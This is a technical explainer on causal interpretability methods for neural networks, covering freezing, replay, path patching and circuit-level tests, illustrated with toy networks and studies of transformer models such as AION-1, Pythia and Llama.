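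Patching alone would miss H. In a similar example from Heimersheim and Nanda, two prompts differ only in which leader they name, so patching between them would miss a component that makes the model answer with a country.

Ablating H together with R also gives a misleading result. Zeroing either one worsens performance by 5, and zeroing both still worsens it by 5. Neither part affects the other, although the complete overlap might suggest that they lie on one route.

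### Three networks with the same single-component results

The same problem can arise when every replacement comes from the corrupted input. Three hypothetical networks each have a head A, a representation R and a bypass B, which stands for everything that reaches the output by another route. In each network, A, R and B are 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, and the output Y falls from 10 to 0.

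| Network | What sets R | Output | Effect of noising or denoising A or R alone | Loss from removing A and R together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | A | $5R + 5B$ | 5 | 5 |
| Parallel | The input | $5A + 5R$ | 5 | 10 |
| Interacting | The input | $5AR + 5\max(A, R, B)$ | 5 | 5 |

Only the chain has a path from A through R. Removing a part here means setting it to its corrupted value, 0, in a clean run.

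In the chain, removing A also sets R to 0, which lowers the output by 5. Restoring A in a corrupted run sets R to 1, which raises the output by 5. Changing R directly has the same effects on the output. In the parallel network, A and R each add 5 to the output independently.

In the interacting network, the first term, $5AR$, needs both A and R, while the second needs at least one of the three parts. Removing either A or R from a clean run eliminates the first term but leaves the second, so the output falls from 10 to 5. Restoring either one in a corrupted run activates the second term, so the output rises from 0 to 5.

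A and R are therefore partly necessary and partly sufficient to exactly the same degree in all three networks. A researcher with only these results could not tell which network produced them, however many prompts the experiments covered.

Removing both parts together distinguishes the parallel network, where the losses add up to 10, from the other two, but it does not distinguish those two from each other. In both, removing R after A causes no further loss. This happens in the chain because removing A had already disabled R, and in the interacting network because the term that needed both parts was already gone and B maintains the other term. A total loss no larger than the loss from removing one part alone can therefore come from a path or from an interaction between two independent parts.

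Restoring both parts in a corrupted run would distinguish these two networks, since it recovers 5 in the chain and 10 in the interacting network. But a small change to the interacting network removes that difference too. If the output is $5ARB + 5\max(A, R, B)$, the single-component effects are all still 5, removing both A and R costs 5, and restoring both recovers 5. These results all match the chain, although A still has no influence on R.

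### Freezing and replay

The experiments so far all set R to its value on the clean or the corrupted input, or let it respond without isolating the response. To test the path, the researcher needs a further value, the one R takes when A alone changes. Write $A_1$ and $R_1$ for the clean values, $A_0$ for A's corrupted value, and $R_A$ for the value R takes in a clean run after the researcher sets A to $A_0$. With everything else free to respond, there are three losses to compare:

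$$\text{free} = Y(A_1, R_1) - Y(A_0, R_A),$$
$$\text{frozen} = Y(A_1, R_1) - Y(A_0, R_1),$$
$$\text{replay} = Y(A_1, R_1) - Y(A_1, R_A).$$

If A has no effect on R, then $R_A$ equals $R_1$, so the frozen loss equals the free loss and the replay loss is zero. This holds whatever function the later layers compute, so an interaction between A and R cannot by itself produce a false sign of a path. If freezing R changes A's effect, or replaying R changes the output, then A changed R, and that change affects the output in at least one of the two settings.

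A convenient summary is the mediated fraction:

$$\text{mediated fraction} = 1 - \frac{\text{loss from changing A with R frozen}}{\text{loss from changing A with R free}}.$$

| Network | R free | R frozen | R replayed | Mediated fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Parallel | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Interacting | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

In the chain, freezing R at 1 prevents A's removal from having any effect. In the other two networks, R would have stayed at 1 anyway, so freezing it makes no difference. Freezing and replay therefore distinguish the chain from the interacting network, but distinguishing the interacting network from the parallel one requires joint removal.

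The result depends on the value at which the researcher holds R. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (Miles, 2022) describes a similar-looking quantity from medical statistics, the proportion eliminated. In its example, two HIV drug regimens differ in how often treatment fails, and patients differ in how reliably they take their pills. The proportion eliminated is the share of the difference between regimens that would disappear if every patient were made to take the pills at one fixed rate. This share is useful for policy, but Miles notes that it cannot be interpreted as mediation.

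Suppose the researcher holds R in the interacting network at 0, its corrupted value, both before and after removing A. The output is 5 each time, so removing A has no effect and the proportion eliminated is 1. It would be a mistake to conclude that A acts through R, because A never influenced R. A's effect just depended on R being present. The researcher can avoid this mistake by freezing R at its own clean value on the same prompt, but not by freezing it at zero or at an average over many prompts.

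This also explains why joint removal failed. The loss from removing both parts, minus the loss from removing R alone, is the effect of A with R frozen at its corrupted value, which is the wrong value to freeze it at. For the chain and the interacting network, this effect is $5 - 5 = 0$.

The part of A's effect that remains when R is frozen includes the effect through every route that avoids R. A real network has many such routes, so the remaining effect is not necessarily a direct effect of A on the output. In *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a late head depends on the output of an early MLP layer, but the direct connection between them carries almost none of this dependence. The influence reaches the head through other components, which the experiments did not identify.

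*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports a head that passes the usual tests of necessity and sufficiency, though those tests do not show how its effect reaches the output. The researchers used AION-1 to estimate the redshifts of galaxies from images and brightness measurements. Zeroing one head in the first block lowered $R^2$, the share of variation the estimates explain, by 0.052, while zeroing the next most important head in that block lowered it by 0.003. When the researchers fixed the other eleven heads in the block at their averages, $R^2$ was 0.928, compared with 0.931 for the intact model. The head is therefore largely responsible for what that block contributes, but freezing four later heads that also matter for the task removed only 3% of its effect on the dustiest galaxies.

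A freeze can also miss a path because the network may hold the same information in more than one place. In the same model, the researchers edited the output of the first block to erase the direction that encodes how widely a galaxy's light is spread. A probe, which is a linear classifier or regression, could no longer recover that property there, but could recover it almost perfectly after the attention layer of the next block. Freezing a representation at one layer, or in one set of heads, may therefore block only some of the routes by which the information affects the output. A low mediated fraction is evidence that little of the effect passes through the frozen site, but weaker evidence that little of it depends on the information represented there.

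### Mediation and amplification

In the chain, A affects the output only through R. R might instead boost or dampen a signal that A sends directly to the output. Heimersheim and Nanda call this amplification or calibration. Freezing and replay, like path patching, can distinguish this from mediation when R and the direct connection are the only routes from A to the output, and each case produces a recognisable pattern of results.

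In the next table, R copies A in every row, and the clean values are again 1.

| Case | Output | R free | R frozen | R replayed | Mediated fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R carries everything | $5R$ | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| R adds to A's signal | $3A + 2R$ | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.4 |
| R cancels part of A's signal | $8A - 3R$ | 5 | 8 | −3 | −0.6 |
| R multiplies A's signal | $2A + 3AR$ | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

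Removing A causes a drop of 5 in every row, and removing R has some effect in every row. Testing each component separately would show that both matter, but not that A's effect takes different routes in different rows. "A acts through R" is accurate when R carries everything, but when R adds to A's signal, A acts partly through R and partly directly.

When R cancels part of A's signal, the mediated fraction is negative. R normally subtracts 3 from the output, but stops when A is removed. Freezing R preserves the subtraction, so removing A does more damage than it does when R is free to change. This is the counterweight pattern from studies of self-repair. The path from A through R exists, but it works against A's direct effect, so the mediated fraction is not a share that must lie between 0 and 1.

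The multiplying case is the easiest to misread because the mediated fraction is 0, as in the parallel network, even though A changes R and R affects the output. When A is removed, R has no signal to multiply, so holding R at its clean value recovers none of the lost output. Replay detects the connection because it keeps A in place and gives R the value it would have had without A, which lowers the output from 5 to 2.

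The two controls differ because freezing measures what R's change adds once A has gone, while replay measures what it does while A is still there. The gap between them is an interaction between A and R, of the same kind as the one between noising and denoising. A mediated fraction of 0 does not by itself rule out a path. Reporting the free, frozen and replay losses is more informative, especially when the free loss is small, because dividing by a number near zero can make the fraction very large or reverse its sign.

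### When the links of a chain do not join

Another way to argue for a path is to test each link separately. One experiment shows that changing A changes R, and a second shows that changing R changes the output. Psychologists call this a causal-chain design. It improves on two single-component tests because it includes direct evidence that A influences R. Neither the parallel nor the interacting network would produce that evidence.

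Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, regard experiments on mediators as an improvement on correlational evidence. But they argue that some threats to valid inference arise mainly in the study of mediation, and that experiments cannot overcome them. Randomising the cause and the mediator separately does not guarantee that the two effects belong to the same process.

One reason is that the links may hold on different prompts. Suppose that R is 1 on every clean prompt, and that a set of prompts falls into two halves:

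| Prompts | R after removing A | Loss from setting R to 0 | Loss from replaying R |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second half | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |

On average, removing A lowers R by 0.5, and setting R to 0 lowers the output by 5. Multiplying the two gives an estimated effect of 2.5 along the path. But A changes R only on prompts where the output does not depend on R, so no prompt has a path from A through R to the output. If A changed R on the same prompts where R mattered, the averages would be the same but the true effect would be 5. The product can therefore overestimate or underestimate the effect.

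Miles turns this point into a requirement he calls the sharp null criterion. A measure of an indirect effect should be zero whenever no individual has an indirect effect. He shows that a popular family of measures fails this criterion without further assumptions. These measures draw each person's mediator value at random from similar people instead of using the value that the treatment would have caused in that person. *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) accepts the criticism and proposes measures intended to avoid the problem.

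Network researchers could make the same mistake by pooling values across prompts. In the example above, R is 0 on half of the prompts after A's removal. If a researcher draws R's replayed value at random from the whole set, half of the draws are 0, and each of these causes a loss of 10 when it is used on a prompt from the second half. The average loss is 2.5, even though the path does not exist on any prompt. Replaying each prompt's own value gives the correct loss of zero, and this is easy in a network because runs can be repeated exactly.

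The two links may also concern different parts of R. A representation is usually a vector, and two experiments can change it in different ways. Suppose R has two coordinates, A sets the first, and later layers read only the second. Removing A changes R, and ablating all of R changes the output, so both links pass their tests. But A's change never reaches the output, because it affects only the coordinate that later layers ignore. Replay again gives an effect of zero, since it reproduces A's change and leaves the second coordinate untouched.

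Two effects can also fail to form a path because A changes R too little. If A moves R from 1 to 0.9 and later layers respond only when R falls below 0.5, a test that sets R to 0 will find an effect that A does not cause through R.

### Dependence without transitivity

Even when two causal links hold in the same situation, the final outcome may not depend on the first cause. Mueller (2024) illustrates this in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducks because of the boulder and survives because he ducked. Yet his survival does not depend on the boulder, since he would also have lived if it had never moved.

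The hiker survives with or without the boulder, so the boulder's total effect on his survival is zero. If the boulder rolls but the hiker behaves as he would have without it, he does not duck, and he dies. There is therefore a path from the boulder through the ducking to survival, and its effect exactly offsets the boulder's direct threat. The mediated fraction is undefined here because its denominator, the total effect, is zero.

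Mueller cites conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern under which dependence does carry over from link to link. It is enough, for example, that A can bring about every value R can take and that every causal path from A to the output passes through R. Mueller argues that neural networks will rarely meet these conditions. Many other components influence R, and the number of routes around it grows quickly with the number of layers. The whole residual stream at the end of a layer, taken across every token position, would be a bottleneck, but it is too large to explain much. A single head, neuron or direction gives a clearer explanation but usually leaves other routes open.

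Testing only the first link in a path can still be useful. Mueller examined a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The circuit included a fourth-layer feature that responds to sequences of numbers, but no connections leading into it, because the search had kept only features that affected the final answer. Mueller ran a new search with that feature's activation as the outcome and found earlier features that detect particular numbers. These feed into features for lists of numbers, and then into features for increasing sequences.

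These connections help to explain how the network builds the representation, but they do not show that each earlier feature affects the answer. Some features in the new circuit, for example, respond to numbers inside citations and may reflect Mueller's prompts more than the general behaviour. According to Mueller, requiring an effect on the answer misses useful intermediate steps, while including every local connection produces a graph too large to interpret.

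### A likely link that was missing

Sometimes the first link in a proposed path fails. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B patterns to complete, such as AAABAAA, where the correct answer is B. They identified "repetition heads", which attend to the repeated items, and "concept heads", whose outputs reflect the abstract pattern across different words and question formats. Heads with a stronger repetition profile tended to score higher as concept heads, with a rank correlation of 0.45, and the two groups were in overlapping layers. These results alone would have suggested that the repetition heads help the model by supplying the representation of the pattern.

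Removing 130 repetition heads lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 65.0%, a net loss of 11 correct answers out of 200. Pinier and colleagues then examined 73 concept heads in later layers. A classifier trained on the intact model still identified the pattern from these heads' outputs on every trial. A score for how well the outputs preserve the pattern across formats rose slightly, from 0.401 to 0.427. When the researchers removed random sets of other heads that did roughly similar damage, this score fell by 0.017 on average.

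The loss of accuracy therefore probably does not come from losing the measured pattern information. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the path but leaves other versions open. The classifier was already perfect, so it could not detect a small weakening of the signal. Both measures also cover only information about the pattern, and removing the repetition heads may have changed something else in the concept heads' outputs that later layers use. Putting those changed outputs into an otherwise intact run would test this directly, since any loss would have to come through the concept heads. This test would not show whether the repetition heads normally supply the pattern and other heads replace them after the ablation.

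## Experiments that change two components together

To test whether one component acts through another, a researcher has to change the earlier one and control the later one. Freezing and replay control the later component's whole output, whereas path patching controls a single connection, so that the change in one component reaches only one other component directly.

### Path patching step by step

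Take an earlier head A, the sender, and a later head X, the receiver. Removing A's influence on X alone takes five steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store every component's output.
2. Choose a replacement for A's output, such as zero or its output on a corrupted prompt.
3. Work out the input X would get if A had sent the replacement and every component between them had kept its clean output. The residual stream is a sum, so this is the clean stream minus A's output plus the replacement.
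4. Compute X's queries, keys and values from that input, and then X's new output.
5. Run the clean prompt again with X's new output in place, and let every later component respond.

Suppose the stream entering X is 10 and A supplied 4 of it. If a researcher replaces A's contribution to X's input with zero, X computes from 6, while every other component that reads A's output still receives the full 10. A and the components between A and X keep their clean outputs, and X and everything after it recompute. A researcher can narrow the change by altering only X's queries, as Wang and colleagues did with the Name Movers.

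The routes that the result covers depend on how the experiment treats the components between A and X. If all of them keep their clean outputs, the test covers only the direct connection. If the MLP layers recompute, it also covers routes from A through an MLP layer to X. Two studies that report path patching from A to X can therefore have measured different sets of routes.

In both path patching and replay, A keeps its normal effect on the rest of the network while X responds as if A had changed. But in a full replay, X takes the value it had after A's change reached it by every route. Path patching usually includes only one of those routes, so a small result does not show that X carries little of A's effect.

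### Why single cuts miss joint routes

Cutting one connection at a time can also miss an effect that travels by several routes. Suppose A sends a signal to two receivers, X and Z. Each outputs 1 when the signal arrives and 0 when it doesn't. The table shows the loss from cutting each connection, for three ways later layers might combine the receivers' outputs.

| Output | Cut A to X | Cut A to Z | Cut both |
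|---|---|---|---|
| $5\max(X, Z)$ | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| $5XZ$ | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| $2.5X + 2.5Z$ | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

A's whole effect is 5 in every row, but the losses from cutting one connection at a time add up to 0, 10 and 5. Each connection looks irrelevant on its own when either receiver is enough, and appears to carry the whole effect when the output needs both.

Testing every combination is impractical. GPT-2 small has 9,504 connections from one head to another in a later layer, so there are about 45 million pairs of connections. An effect could also be spread over a hundred connections that each carry 1% of it.

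Researchers can test joint routes with less compute by freezing a set of later components. They remove A and hold every member of the set at its clean output, which blocks all routes through the set at once, including routes between members. The result still depends on which components they include in the set.

### Two heads in AION-1

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* combined path patching with freezing to investigate why images improve AION-1's redshift estimates. Adding images to brightness measurements raises $R^2$ from 0.869 to 0.931.

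They traced most of this gain to the first of the model's 12 blocks. In one experiment, they gave the model another galaxy's image, and restoring the first block's clean contribution brought $R^2$ back to 0.931. Putting only that block's corrupted contribution into a clean run lowered $R^2$ to −0.11. No other block passed both tests.

In the first block, Head 1 appears to measure how widely a galaxy's light is spread. A probe recovers this property from the head's output with an $R^2$ of 0.767, against 0.643 for the next best head. Yet zeroing Head 1 changed the $R^2$ of the redshift estimates by less than 0.002 in every group of galaxies, from the most compact to the most extended. Replacing its output with its output for a galaxy of similar redshift but very different extent also had a negligible effect.

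The model appears to use spatial extent despite the null result. Replacing each galaxy's image with a compact blob of the same brightness lowered $R^2$ to 0.556, far below the 0.869 that the model achieves without images. The drop was largest for the most extended galaxies, whose images the blob misrepresented most. Head 1 probably has little effect because the same information is available elsewhere. A probe on the other eleven heads recovers spatial extent with an $R^2$ of 0.771, slightly better than a probe on Head 1 alone.

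By contrast, head 3 is necessary for most of the gain from images and, within the first block, nearly sufficient for it. In the dustiest fifth of galaxies, zeroing it lowered $R^2$ from 0.863 to 0.754, slightly below the 0.774 from brightness measurements alone. With the other eleven heads fixed at their averages, the model kept at least 87% of the gain in every fifth of the sample.

Head 3's contribution is unknown. A probe recovers the amount of dust from the head's output only weakly, with an $R^2$ of 0.264. Erasing this dust information did no more damage than a control erasure fitted to shuffled labels. The method can detect information that the model uses, because erasing the direction that tracks how images change the redshift estimate lowered $R^2$ by 0.019 more than its control did.

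Joint removal also matters inside this head, which writes an output at each of 576 image tokens. In the dustiest galaxies, zeroing the output at the 112 central tokens produced 3.0% of the full effect, and zeroing it at the other 464 produced 41.9%. These add up to 44.9%, so more than half of the effect appears only when both sets are zeroed together, and testing each set separately would miss it.

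### Where Head 3's effect goes

To look for later heads that carry Head 3's effect, the researchers used gradients to estimate the importance of all 144 heads. They then zeroed the highest-ranked heads outside the first block and kept four whose own effect on the dustiest galaxies was large enough. As controls, they used heads from the same blocks with the smallest estimated effects.

| Measurement | Four candidate heads | Control heads |
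|---|---|---|
| Share of Head 3's effect from cutting one connection, all galaxies | At most 7.1% | At most 0.16% |
| Size of the change in the receiving head's output, relative to that output | 79–105% | 49–79% |
| Share of Head 3's effect removed by freezing four heads together, dustiest galaxies | 3.0% (−0.6% to 6.4%) | −4.1% (−5.1% to −3.2%) |

The outputs of the later heads, including the control heads, depend strongly on Head 3. But the changes Head 3 causes in those outputs have little effect on the redshift estimate.

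The controls show that freezing heads can change the result even when those heads are unlikely mediators. Removing Head 3 did slightly more damage with the control heads frozen, which is why their share is negative. The researchers note that the candidates' 3.0% and the controls' −4.1% are similar in size. If the control result is a better baseline than zero, the candidates mediate about 7% of the effect, which is still small.

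Heads with the least effect on the task are a lenient control, though. A stricter control would use heads whose outputs change just as much when Head 3 is missing, since freezing them would create an equally large mismatch with the rest of the network.

The path-patching and freezing results do not fully agree. The three largest single-connection shares add up to about 16%, but freezing all four heads removes only 3%. The two tests cover different galaxies, and path patching keeps Head 3's normal output everywhere else, while freezing removes it. Cutting a connection also changes the receiving head's output so much that some of the loss may come from general disruption.

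$R^2$ is also poorly suited to dividing an effect into shares, because it depends on squared errors. Suppose that cutting a connection moved every estimate a quarter as far as removing Head 3 does, and that these movements were unrelated to the model's existing errors. The cut would then cause one-sixteenth, or about 6%, of the loss in $R^2$ that removing the head causes. A 7% share of the lost $R^2$ could therefore reflect a much larger share of the change in the estimates. Freezing instead overstates the share, since preventing a quarter of every movement would remove about 44% of the loss. The 3% is therefore stronger evidence against a large role for these four heads than the path-patching figures are.

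The researchers conclude that no dominant route runs through the heads they tested. They did not test the MLP layers, many weak connections acting together, or a direct effect of Head 3's output on the part of the model that produces the estimate. They also selected only candidate heads that matter when zeroed alone, so they could have missed a pair of heads that each carry the effect when the other is absent.

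### Persuasion through attention patterns

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) found more positive evidence for a path in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*. They gave four language models multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, then added a passage arguing for a wrong option. They examined the cases in which a model switched to that option.

In their proposed mechanism, heads in earlier layers read keywords in the passage, such as the name of the wrong answer, and alter a feature of the answer options. This feature determines which option a few "decision heads" in the middle layers attend to and then copy.

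Sun and colleagues first tested whether persuasion changes where a decision head attends or what it copies. In Llama-3 8B, restoring the clean output of the main decision head, L17H24, raised the probability of the right answer by 47.28 percentage points. Restoring only its attention pattern, while leaving the value vectors as they were under persuasion, raised it by 42.10 points, so most of the recovery comes from where the head attends.

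They then tested whether earlier layers affect the answer through those attention patterns. For a matched prompt, they replaced the name of the wrong answer in the passage with a phrase such as "a person", keeping only versions that the model answered correctly. Copying one early attention layer's output from the persuasive prompt into the anonymised one made the right answer less likely. They followed this with two dependence controls:

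- **Replay.** They recorded the decision heads' attention patterns after the copy and put only those patterns into an otherwise untouched run on the anonymised prompt.
- **Freezing.** They made the copy again but held the decision heads' attention patterns at their values in the untouched run.

They also did both with the roles of the two prompts reversed. Replaying the patterns reproduced much of the early layer's effect, and freezing them suppressed much of it. Sun and colleagues describe the mediated share as "a substantial portion", so they claim only partial mediation.

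The result is difficult to explain by amplification alone, because freezing and replay agree in both directions. Suppose the attention patterns only multiplied a signal that reached the output by another route. When the copy adds that signal, replaying the patterns alone would do nothing, because there would be no signal to multiply. When the copy removes the signal, freezing the patterns would leave the copy's effect in place. The mediator is also narrow, because the experiment fixed only the named heads' attention from the last token. Each head still computed its value vectors from the current run, so any effect that travelled through the values could still reach the output.

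For the comparison sets, Sun and colleagues hand-picked other middle-layer heads that also helped the right answer when restored. Freezing or replaying these "auxiliary" heads alone generally accounted for less of the effect than the decision heads did, and combining the two groups generally accounted for more. This suggests that the path involves more heads than the main ones. Unlike the control heads in the AION-1 study, the auxiliary heads do not show how much a set of unrelated heads would change the result.

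The evidence is less direct for the feature that is supposed to link the two stages. Sun and colleagues showed that early layers shift this feature, and that changing it directly makes the decision heads favour a chosen option. On the factual questions, a large change raised the selection rate for that option from the 25% baseline to between 56% and 90%, depending on the model. These experiments test the two links separately. Freezing the feature while changing an early layer would show how much of the layer's effect on attention passes through that one dimension.

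Sun and colleagues also copied the outputs of eight selected early heads together. The right answer's probability differed between the two prompts, and they measured how much of that difference the copying reproduced.

| Model | Persuasive outputs into anonymised prompt | Anonymised outputs into persuasive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 72% | 46% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 12% | 63% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 66% | 55% |
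| Qwen3 4B | 32% | 26% |

In Gemma, the eight heads are closer to necessary for persuasion than to sufficient. The probability scale exaggerates this asymmetry. The two changes in probability differ by a factor of about five, while the changes in the right answer's logit relative to the wrong one differ by a factor of 2.6. This experiment let every later component respond, so it measures the heads' total effect. The freezing and replay tests used whole attention layers, so they do not establish how much of these eight heads' effect passes through the decision heads.

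### A dependence with no direct connection

*Copying Before Suppression* studied the indirect object task in Pythia language models of three sizes. In each fully trained model, the researchers found a head that attends to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's score. In the 160M model, replacing this head's output with its average lowered the logit difference from 3.79 to 1.13.

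They tested whether the head depends on the first MLP layer by replacing that layer's output with its output on a prompt without a repeated name. The head's attention to the second mention fell from 0.93 to 0.68 in the 160M model, from 0.34 to 0.16 in the 410M model and from 0.53 to 0.28 in the 1B model.

To isolate the direct connection, they added only the difference between the MLP layer's two outputs to the head's input. The direct connection accounted for none of the change in attention at any size and at most 0.06% of the effect on the logit difference. They therefore attribute the influence to intermediate components.

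Pythia's design may explain why the share of the attention change was exactly zero. In these models, a layer's MLP takes the same input as its attention heads, not their output, so the first MLP's output at a position depends only on the token there. The two prompts differ only at the second mention. The first MLP's output is therefore the same for both prompts at the last position, where the suppressing head forms its query, and a direct connection into the query carries no difference between them. The researchers explain the test in terms of the head's query input, so it probably does not show how much of the dependence enters directly through the head's keys at the second mention.

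The same study used the interaction formula to test an explanation of an early stage in training, when the models prefer the repeated name. One possibility was that a model detects the match between the two mentions and gives the name an extra boost. Let $z_{11}$ be the name's logit when it appears in both positions, $z_{10}$ and $z_{01}$ its logit when it appears in only one, and $z_{00}$ its logit when it appears in neither. An extra boost would make

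$$z_{11} - z_{10} - z_{01} + z_{00}$$

positive. It was −1.052 in the released 160M model and negative in the other three models tested. The two mentions together raise the name's score by less than the sum of their separate effects, which is evidence against the proposed boost.

The researchers also combined components to see how much of the final behaviour they could rebuild. In the 410M model, they copied the suppressing head's fully trained weights into the early checkpoint, which closed 67.9% of the gap between the early and final logit differences. Adding the trained weights of eight heads that write the right name raised this to 88.1%. Both tests included the suppressing head, so the extra 20 points do not show whether it and the other eight heads contribute independently or depend on each other.

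### Testing what a connection carries

Path patching can also test which information passes along a connection. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained three small transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. The input gives a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, and the answer is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

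For example, 100 in base 16 is $6 \times 16 + 4$, so the answer is 6 when $D = 1$ and 4 when $D = 0$. The networks gave the correct answer for 99.83% of unfamiliar combinations of number and base.

A network might follow the formula by calculating $B^D$, then $N/B^D$, and then the answer. At the token for $D$, probes recovered $B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 1.00 and $N/B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 0.96. This is weak evidence that the networks had learned to calculate with these quantities, because probes also recovered much of both from the same networks before training.

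Darade and Thorat then tested what the answer positions receive from the $D$ token. They ran a source prompt but replaced the $D$ token's keys and values with those from a donor prompt, only for attention from the answer positions. Each donor differed from the source in only one of $N$, $B$ and $D$. The example donors in this table are for a source with $N = 100$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, whose answer is 06.

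| Donor differs in | Example donor | Donor's answer | Output matches source | Output matches donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $N$ | $N = 200$, $B = 16$, $D = 1$ | 12 | 100% | 0% |
| $B$ | $N = 100$, $B = 10$, $D = 1$ | 00 | 100% | 0% |
| $D$ | $N = 100$, $B = 16$, $D = 0$ | 04 | 0% | 99.84% |

If the answer positions relied on $N/B^D$ from the $D$ token, a donor with a different $N$ or $B$ should have changed the answer, but only the donor's digit position carried over. The $D$ token's activations contain $N/B^D$, but the answer positions do not use it when they attend to that token.

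Darade and Thorat blocked attention from the answer positions to the $D$ token. Accuracy fell to 73.08% when they blocked it in only the first two layers, but stayed at 99.75% when they blocked it in the last six. The important information therefore moves from the $D$ token to the answer positions early, whereas the probes recovered $N/B^D$ best after further processing.

Darade and Thorat limit their conclusion to this route. The answer positions also receive $N$ and $B$ from other tokens and may calculate the quotient themselves. If they do, a conflicting quotient from the $D$ token might make no difference, just as changing one input to an OR gate can have no effect. Patching the separate routes from $N$ and $B$ together with the route from $D$ would help to test this. Scoring only whole answers could also hide a small shift in the logits.

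### Combinations the network never produces

Freezing combines the edited state of an earlier component with the unedited state of a later one. The network may never produce that combination on its own, and later layers may respond to the mismatch.

Suppose R copies A, and the output is $5A$, plus another 5 if A and R are equal. Both are 1 in the clean run, so the output is 10. The next table compares this network with one in which R cancels part of A's signal.

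| Output | Loss from removing A, R free | R frozen | R replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5A$, plus 5 if $A = R$ | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| $10A - 5R$ | 5 | 10 | −5 |

In both networks, removing A does twice as much damage when R is frozen, so the mediated fraction is −1. In the first network, the extra damage comes only from a mismatch between A and R that never occurs in an ordinary run. In the second, R is a counterweight. Replay distinguishes these two networks because lowering a counterweight improves the output, while creating a mismatch harms it. A real network could combine both patterns, so replay will not always identify the cause of the extra damage.

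Replaying several values between the clean and edited ones can show whether the effect grows gradually or appears as soon as the two components disagree. Control heads also help estimate how much of the result comes from freezing itself, as the −4.1% in AION-1 shows.

### When blocking must succeed

Researchers can avoid overlooking routes by freezing more of the network, but if they freeze enough of it, the result is certain in advance. Suppose they change an early component and then restore the whole residual stream after layer 6, at every token position. In a standard transformer, the later layers receive no other input, so they compute exactly what they computed in the clean run. The loss is therefore zero and the mediated fraction is 1, even if the network's weights are random.

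Smaller blocks carry no such guarantee:

| What the researcher freezes | Must the mediated fraction be 1? | What a high fraction shows |
|---|---|---|
| The whole stream after a layer, at every position | Yes | Nothing about the particular mechanism |
| The whole stream after a layer, at the last position | Only after the final layer | Most of the effect has reached that position by that layer |
| One direction in the stream, at the last position | No | Most of the effect depends on the value along that direction |
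| The attention patterns of named heads | No | Most of the effect depends on where those heads attend |

Restoring only the last position is informative because later attention heads can still bring in changed information from other positions. Suppose restoring the last position after layer 3 removes 10% of an early component's effect, and restoring it after layer 8 removes 95%. Most of the effect must then arrive at the last position between those layers. The result doesn't show which heads bring it there or what form it takes.

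When the model generates several tokens, the guarantee applies only if the block also covers each new position. New tokens attend to earlier positions in every layer, including the layers before the block, where the activations are still changed. If the block covers only the prompt, the change can still affect the new tokens through those earlier layers, so near-total mediation is a finding about the network rather than a guaranteed result.

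The same reasoning applies when the change is training. If training altered only the layers before the block, restoring the original model's stream at every position must restore the original behaviour. If training also altered later layers, those layers process the restored stream with new weights. A fraction close to 1 then shows that the changes to the later layers have little effect on the behaviour by themselves, but it does not identify what the earlier layers learned to represent.

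To locate a mediator, the researcher has to freeze a smaller part of the residual stream and compare the result with freezing other parts of the same size. The residual stream in GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions. If freezing one direction removes 60% of an effect and freezing a random direction removes almost none, that locates the mediator much more precisely than a mediated fraction of 1 for all 768 dimensions.

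## Tests of whole circuits

Every head in a proposed circuit may pass its own test even if the heads together fail to produce the behaviour. The circuit may also produce the behaviour but leave out parts that the network normally uses. Wang and colleagues therefore tested their 26 heads together, using three criteria that later studies use or adapt.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

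Let $F(S)$ be the average logit difference when researchers keep the components in $S$ and ablate the others. The whole network is $M$, the circuit is $C$, and $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without the components in $K$.

| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | $\lvert F(M) - F(C) \rvert$ is small |
| Completeness | $\lvert F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \rvert$ is small for every subset $K$ of $C$ |
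| Minimality | For every component $v$ in $C$, there is a subset $K$ of the others for which $\lvert F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K) \rvert$ is large |

Suppose heads A and B do the same job, and the network scores 1 if either is present and 0 otherwise. A circuit containing only A is faithful, because it scores 1 like the full network. It is incomplete, because removing A drops the circuit's score to 0, while the network without A still has B and scores 1. A circuit containing both heads passes all three tests. Removing A alone from this circuit changes nothing, but if the subset $K$ containing B is removed first, removing A takes the score from 1 to 0, so A counts as needed even though it is redundant.

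The 26-head circuit came within 0.46 of the full network's logit difference of 3.56. Completeness is much harder to check, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets and researchers can try only a sample. Several later studies, including the one by Chen and colleagues, instead remove the whole circuit and check that the behaviour disappears.

Testing whether removing a circuit destroys a behaviour can pass circuits that the original criterion would reject. If a behaviour needs both components A and B, removing A alone destroys it, so a circuit containing only A passes. That circuit would fail the original test because A cannot produce the behaviour without B.

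### How group knockouts revealed the backup heads

Wang and colleagues found the Backup Name Mover Heads by ablating all three Name Mover Heads together and remeasuring the other heads' direct effects on the answer. They labelled eight heads as backups because their direct effects now exceeded a 2% threshold, but only four of these behaved much like Name Movers.

Tests on the intact network barely detect some of these heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised individual heads with and without the Name Movers in place. A positive number means the head supports the right name.

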